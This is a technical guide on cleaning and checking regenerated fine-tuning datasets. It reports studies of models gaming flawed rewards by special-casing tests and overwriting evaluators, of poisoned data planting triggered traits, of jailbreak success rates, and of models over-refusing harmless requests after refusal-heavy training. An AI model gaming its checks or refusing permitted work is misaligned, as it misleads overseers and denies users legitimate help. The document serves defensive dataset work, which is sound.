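*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, presented at ICML in 2026, uses different prompts for generation and training. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour. The developer then replaces that prompt with one that permits the misbehaviour and trains the model on the same answers. For example, the model might be told to be honest when it writes the answers, and told to lie when it trains on them. The model learns to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour.

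The method reduced sycophancy in models whose training signal rewarded sycophancy. It also kept models from writing special code to pass incorrect tests and from overwriting the functions that evaluated their work. These experiments trained a model on its own answers, scored by a flawed system, whereas regeneration usually trains a student on another model's answers. The method can make a model somewhat worse at following instructions, since it trains on answers that don't do what the prompt asked.

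Regeneration creates a similar contrast if the developer removes the careful system prompt after generation but keeps the steering prompt in the training pair.

The opposite contrast is dangerous, and a developer can create it by accident. Suppose the regenerator answers a steering prompt x, and the developer later tidies the prompt into a plain version x₀ but keeps the answer. With s as the system prompt, training now minimises

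−E[log P_θ(y | x₀)], where y ~ R( · | s, x).

This loss is lowest when the student's answers to x₀ have the same distribution as the regenerator's answers to x. So the developer has removed the steering from the prompt but trained its effect into the student's responses to ordinary requests.

Filtering out the bad answers may not prevent this. In *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, the same contrast increased cheating even though every training solution was honest. That experiment covered one kind of coding task, and nobody appears to have tested late cleaning on outsiders' prompts, so the warning about order is an inference from a related set-up.

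The table sets out the four possible combinations. The lessons in the last column are partly inferred too.

| Regenerator answers | Student trains on | Likely lesson for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Clean prompt | Good answers to ordinary requests |
| Clean prompt | Steering prompt | Resistance to the steering |
| Steering prompt | Steering prompt | Bad answers, partly limited to similar prompts |
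| Steering prompt | Clean prompt | Bad answers to ordinary requests |

Every edit to a prompt should come before generation. If someone changes the text later, the regenerator has to write a new answer to replace the old one. In a conversation with several turns, this includes the earlier answers that the regenerator reads as context. Cleaning can also make different prompts nearly identical, so duplicates are worth removing again afterwards.

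### Keeping harmful prompts with good refusals

Screening will leave the developer with a set of clearly harmful prompts, which can make the student safer if they are paired with good refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which training data containing about 5% refusals was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Training on too many refusals can make a model refuse almost anything that looks suspicious. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took adversarial prompts that sometimes worked on a Llama model and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers. They trained the model on these pairs alone, then on an equal mixture of these pairs and harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, with ranges covering two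 test sets.

| Training data | Jailbreaks that worked | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Hardest harmful prompts | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% |
| Hardest harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% |
| Random harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% |

The lookalikes undid much of the damage and made the model only slightly less safe, but it still refused far more often than before. A regenerated chat dataset would be much less extreme, because most of its prompts are ordinary questions.

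A few harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones may do more to keep the student from over-refusing than many ordinary questions. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that a model learns to associate refusal with the harmless parts of a harmful request. A model trained to refuse to help create a fake testimonial video, for example, may start refusing harmless requests to create videos. They removed the harmful part from each training request and used the remainder as a harmless example with a helpful answer. With 248 of these matched examples, a Llama 3 model whose refusals had previously been removed refused 21% of ordinary user queries in one test, compared with 57% with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. However, it also complied with 8.0% of the requests in one harmful set, up from 1.4%.

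*Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses a similar method. It turns each harmful training prompt into a harmful paraphrase for the model to refuse and a harmless prompt on a nearby topic for it to answer. This mainly reduced needless refusals of harmless prompts close to the boundary with harmful ones. Both studies suggest that a developer who keeps a harmful prompt should add a harmless neighbour written by a trusted model. If the developer kept all 3,000 jailbreak attempts in the invented pool, they and their neighbours would make up about 2% of the data.

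A model can usually produce a safe answer to an adversarial prompt if it is sampled enough times. Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 adversarial prompts, and the 8-billion-parameter model gave at least one safe answer to all but five. The developer still has to identify the safe answers, which Gupta and colleagues did by a majority vote of three classifiers. It makes sense to drop a prompt when the request is too garbled for anyone to judge the answer, or when the prompt itself contains dangerous instructions or someone's private details, since even a good refusal would leave that material in the dataset.

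## How can the checks be combined and tested before the data is used?

The screens and filters described so far all miss some bad answers. A developer therefore has to combine several of them and measure how much gets past the whole set. A complete pipeline could run in this order:

1. Record where each prompt came from, cap each source and remove near-duplicates.
2. Add test prompts, some steering and some harmless, and keep a private list of them.
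3. Screen the prompts and finish all edits to them.
4. Have the regenerator answer every prompt under a tested system prompt, and log which model version wrote each answer.
5. Filter the individual answers, then test the dataset as a whole for repeated wording and one-sided coverage.
6. Have people read a sample of the remaining answers.
7. Take out the test prompts, train a pilot student on everything else and test it.
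8. Compare the results with limits set in advance, and decide whether to release the dataset.

If a result exceeds its limit, the developer returns to the step that failed, fixes it and repeats the later steps. Each round needs new test prompts, because a filter adjusted to catch the old ones will do better on them than on unfamiliar prompts.

### The Granite pipeline

*Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM pipeline that also checks both prompts and responses. The pipeline is meant to produce dangerous requests paired with safe answers, and it starts from a written policy that lists what a reply may and may not contain.

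A model uses the policy and a few examples to write prompts meant to elicit a forbidden reply. The pipeline removes near-duplicates, and a guard model, Granite Guardian, keeps only the prompts it rates as unsafe. A model then uses the policy to write a reply to each remaining prompt, and Granite Guardian keeps only the replies it rates as safe. The cycle repeats until there are enough examples.

Using one guard model for both checks is less risky in IBM's pipeline than it would be with an untrusted pool. Suppose Granite Guardian fails to flag some type of fraud as unsafe. IBM's pipeline keeps only prompts flagged as unsafe, so it would discard the prompts about that fraud, and the dataset would lack examples of it. A developer cleaning a public pool would use the guard model to remove unsafe prompts instead, so the fraud prompts would pass the screen, and harmful answers to them would pass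 the filter.

IBM's team noticed that the pipeline removed harmless requests that looked malicious. Removing them is appropriate when building a dataset of dangerous requests, but a chat dataset needs them to reduce how often the model refuses harmless requests. Most of the published evaluation covers how legal and technical staff wrote and revised the policies, so it provides little evidence of how often the guard model is wrong.

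### A worked example

Suppose a pool of 200,000 prompts contains 2,000 steering prompts, and the regenerator gives a bad answer to one in ten of them. Without checks, the dataset would contain 200 bad answers.

If the screen had the same error rates as the injection detector that Huang and colleagues tested, it would miss 10.3% of steering prompts and have a false alarm rate of 3.8%. At that miss rate, 206 steering prompts would reach the regenerator, which would produce about 21 bad answers. A filter that catches half of those answers would leave about 10.

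The screen would also discard about 7,500 of the 198,000 clean prompts. In the Chinese-language test described earlier, MD-Judge caught close to half of the unsafe answers but also flagged 7.7% of the safe ones. If the filter made mistakes at the same rate, it would discard nearly 15,000 good answers, although ordinary questions would probably cause fewer false flags than the disguised requests in that test. In total, the developer could lose about 11% of the pool to remove 190 bad answers.

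Accepting more false alarms to catch more bad responses may still be a good trade. *Don't Inoculate Everything* simulated filtering errors by swapping good and bad responses in the training data. Missed bad responses made an unwanted trait leak further into other prompts at every error rate tested, while false alarms changed little. But the test measured only this leakage, and false alarms could still bias a dataset if they fell mainly on good refusals or on questions from one political side.

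The example also assumes that the steering prompts the screen misses are no more effective than the ones it catches. But a prompt that looks ordinary enough to pass the screen may also be better at misleading the regenerator. If three in ten of the missed prompts worked, they would produce about 62 bad answers, and the filter would leave 31 of them.

### When the checks fail together

Multiplying the miss rates assumes that the two checks fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula without that assumption. If the checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the bad cases, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both checks miss a share

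m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

The table applies this to the 200 bad answers, with m₁ = 0.103 for the screen and m₂ = 0.5 for the filter.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Bad answers left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 10 |
| 0.10 | 6.7% | 13 |
| 0.21 | 8.3% | 17 |
| 0.34 (the highest possible with these rates) | 10.3% | 21 |

In the last row, the filter misses everything the screen missed, so it adds nothing. The formula applies only when both checks evaluate the same case. If the screen rewrites prompts, the filter checks answers to the rewritten versions, so its earlier miss rate may no longer apply.

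Studies of model judges suggest that correlations like these are realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for how many independent judges k correlated ones are worth is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

which gives about 3.5 for these ten. With the same correlation, even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a worse result for nine judges from seven model families, which together were worth about two independent votes. Their task was to judge how pairs of sentences relate, which people often disagree about.

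*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, so the screen and the filter should come from different developers. That won't make their errors independent, because the study also found more correlation among accurate models, and Hossain and colleagues found strong correlation between leading judges from different providers.

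Combining different kinds of check may help more than combining similar ones. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. Two model judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. One of those judges combined with fixed text-matching rules missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent checks.

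In a regeneration pipeline, removing duplicates and matching known jailbreak phrases could serve as the rules. But fixed rules are brittle. The rules Yang tested missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set from outside their usual subjects, even though nobody was trying to evade them.

A check's accuracy on its own is also a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. Yang added a pack of cloud computing rules to the rule-based check, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the added rules caught nothing that any group of three model judges had missed.

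Developers should therefore test the assembled pipeline. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards around a small chat model and attacked the whole set. Where the data allowed a comparison, more attacks got through than expected from measuring each safeguard separately. The combined safeguards also refused 83% of harmless test requests, rather than the expected 60%.

### What a random sample can rule out

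Reading a random sample of the finished answers as a final check reveals little about rare faults. If a share p of the answers is bad, the chance of finding none in n random answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. A developer who reads 3,000 random answers and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the bad share is below about 0.1%.

In a dataset of 200,000 answers, 0.1% is 200 bad answers, as many as the example had before any checks. Detecting the 10 that remain after the checks would be much harder. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, people would have to read about a quarter of the dataset.

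*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule. It warns that finding no cases doesn't show there are none, and tells researchers to ask how thorough the search was. Readers may well miss confident false claims and subtle slant, and if they recognise only half of the bad answers they see, the limit doubles to 0.2%, or 400 answers.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that spot checks also get weaker as datasets grow, citing the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in the attack by Souly and colleagues. In a dataset of 200,000 documents, a clean sample of 2,400 would rule out 250 poisoned ones at 95% confidence, but a dataset of two million would require a sample of 24,000.

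### Targeted sampling

Developers can find more bad answers by reading the ones most likely to be bad. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied rare mistakes on school maths problems and found that they clustered on a few inputs. On one type of problem, 82% of a model's mistakes involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues used early mistakes to decide which problems to test more often, then corrected for the uneven sampling with

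estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ f(zᵢ) · P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ).

Here f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, P is how often an input occurs in the full set, and Q is how often the test selects it. An input that the test selects ten times as often as it occurs in the full set counts for a tenth as much. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used the same kind of correction for harmful answers and got reliable estimates with a tenth of the samples.

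Likely places to look in a prompt pool include role-play set-ups, cited sources, pasted documents and subjects that few prompts mention. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 prompts have such a feature, and 150 of the 200 bad answers are responses to those prompts. Reading 3,000 answers at random would find about three bad ones. Reading 1,500 from the suspicious group and 1,500 from the rest would find about 23.

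But the second half of that sample, drawn from the other 190,000 answers, would probably contain no bad ones. By the rule of three, that result would be consistent with up to 380 bad answers there, although the true number is 50. Targeted sampling is therefore good at finding faults the developer expects, but it weakens the evidence about everything else. Kim and colleagues always included some uniform sampling, and they could check each maths answer automatically, which isn't possible for most chat answers.

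### Planting known steering prompts

Sampling estimates how many bad answers remain, but not what share of bad answers each check misses. To measure that, the developer can plant prompts of known types in the pool and record which ones each check flags. Including harmless prompts, some of which resemble attacks, also lets the developer measure the false-alarm rate.

Every check should judge every planted prompt or its answer, even those an earlier check has flagged. With 1,000 planted steering prompts and a one-in-ten success rate, the regenerator would write about 100 bad answers, but only about 10 would come from prompts the screen missed. If the filter judges all 100, the developer can count how many both checks missed without assuming how the checks are correlated. The count would be about 5 if the checks' errors were independent and 10 if they overlapped completely. Counts this small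 are hard to tell apart, so sampling several answers to each prompt would help.

Small tests give imprecise miss rates. The 10.3% in the worked example comes from 126 poisoned submissions, 18 for each of seven types, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 17%. At those rates, between 12 and 34 bad answers would remain after the screen. The rate also varied widely between types, so each type needs its own measurement.

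The developer also has to decide in advance how to count prompts that a check sends to a person for review. In Yang's tests, five conclusions reversed depending on whether these prompts counted as caught.

Planting known poisoned examples in a dataset can reveal that a filter catches almost none of them. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary maths examples and tried several filters. Most filter configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, which looked like normal training data.

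A good score on planted prompts shows only that the checks catch similar prompts. The filters that failed against Phantom Transfer, the attack by Draganov and colleagues, had caught every sample of a standard attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a guard model let through 3% of one automated attack and 19% of another that used about a thirtieth of the first's search budget. Planted prompts should therefore include some that the developer has evolved against the pipeline's own checks, as well as jailbreaks copied from old logs.

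### Training a pilot student

A dataset that passes these tests may still teach something nobody tested for, so the developer should train a pilot student before releasing the dataset. The pilot should use the actual data mixture because Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples that have no effect alone can create a trigger when combined with clean data.

A random tenth of the dataset is a poor substitute for the whole. It has the same share of bad answers but only 20 of them instead of 200, and the number seems to matter more than the share for triggered traits. Testing on a much smaller student can also give misleading results. Draganov and colleagues tested 30 public figures as targets on three sizes of Gemma 3, and the attack shifted preferences for more of the figures in the largest model than in the smaller ones.

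The developer should test the pilot on the same questions with and without each suspicious feature, such as a jailbreak text or an invented source. Many models give worse answers to jailbreak-like prompts anyway, so the test needs a control student trained on the same data without the suspicious prompts. With b as the share of bad answers, the effect of those prompts is

D = [b(pilot, with feature) − b(pilot, without)] − [b(control, with feature) − b(control, without)].

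Suppose the pilot gives bad answers 12% of the time with the feature and 2% without it, while the control gives 7% and 2%. Then D is 5 percentage points. With 500 answers in each of the four groups, the margin of error is about 4 points, so even an effect this large would barely stand out from chance. The developer should also test loosely similar features, since some of the triggers described earlier also worked with wording that wasn't in the training data.

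### Audits of the trained model

A comparison like this works only for features the developer already suspects. An audit searches more widely for odd behaviour in the finished model. Draganov and colleagues ran several kinds of audit on their Phantom Transfer students. In the simplest, they asked each student four direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was and what it was loyal to. GPT-5 then judged whether anything seemed off. The table shows how often GPT-5 judged that something did.

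| Student | Trained to favour Reagan | Trained to favour Catholicism when Reagan comes up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, not poisoned | 30% | 10% |

Direct questions exposed every student with the general trait, but they also raised a false alarm for the unpoisoned model 30% of the time. If one dataset in 20 were poisoned, about 85% of the alarms from such an audit would be false. The alarms also revealed little about what was wrong. Depending on the student, GPT-5 identified the problem as steered sentiment in 0% to 60% of cases, and it never mentioned Reagan for two of the four students.

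The audit did much worse on triggered traits, which is unsurprising because none of the questions contained the trigger. Only Gemma 3 stood out clearly from the unpoisoned model, and GPT-5 never identified a trigger in any of the students.

Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another at length, did no better. Its default version scored behaviour that needs attention on a scale of 0 to 10, giving the students with the general trait 6.2 to 7.8 and the unpoisoned model 6.4. Draganov and colleagues recommend adding methods that examine a model's internals, such as comparing its activity before and after fine-tuning.

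A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe to release, especially if the concern is a trigger. The measured miss rates and the paired tests of suspicious features should count for more. No single number of remaining bad answers is safe in every case. Ten unrelated mistakes among 200,000 answers would probably do little, but in PoisonForge ten poisoned examples among 1,000 were enough to plant a detail in one narrow task.

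### What to record with the dataset

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping auditable records of what data went into a model and where it came from. For a regenerated dataset, the records should also cover how the developer produced and checked the answers.

| Record | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Source and date of each prompt, with the original text and any edits | Removing everything from a source that turns out to be hostile |
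| Regenerator version for each answer | Replacing only the answers that a faulty version wrote |
| Full system prompt and any templates | Tracing a slant or missing corrections to the developer's own instructions |
| Screens and filters, with versions, thresholds and what they removed | Restoring good examples that a faulty check discarded |
| Miss and false-alarm rates for each type of prompt, with the number of tests | Judging whether the checks cover a newly discovered attack |
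| Pilot and audit results, with the questions used | Repeating the same tests on the final student |

The developer should log the model version that produced each response as well as the version requested. When Yang requested one Claude model by its general name, an older version handled 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field recorded with each call. Fable's fallback to older models could cause the same problem during regeneration.

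The rules behind the filters need version numbers too. Baracaldo and colleagues report that auditors required them when IBM sought certification for how it develops its Granite models. The version history also helped the team track which definitions it had used for each dataset. Without that history, a later user who finds an unsafe answer can't tell whether the filter missed it or the policy allowed it at the time.
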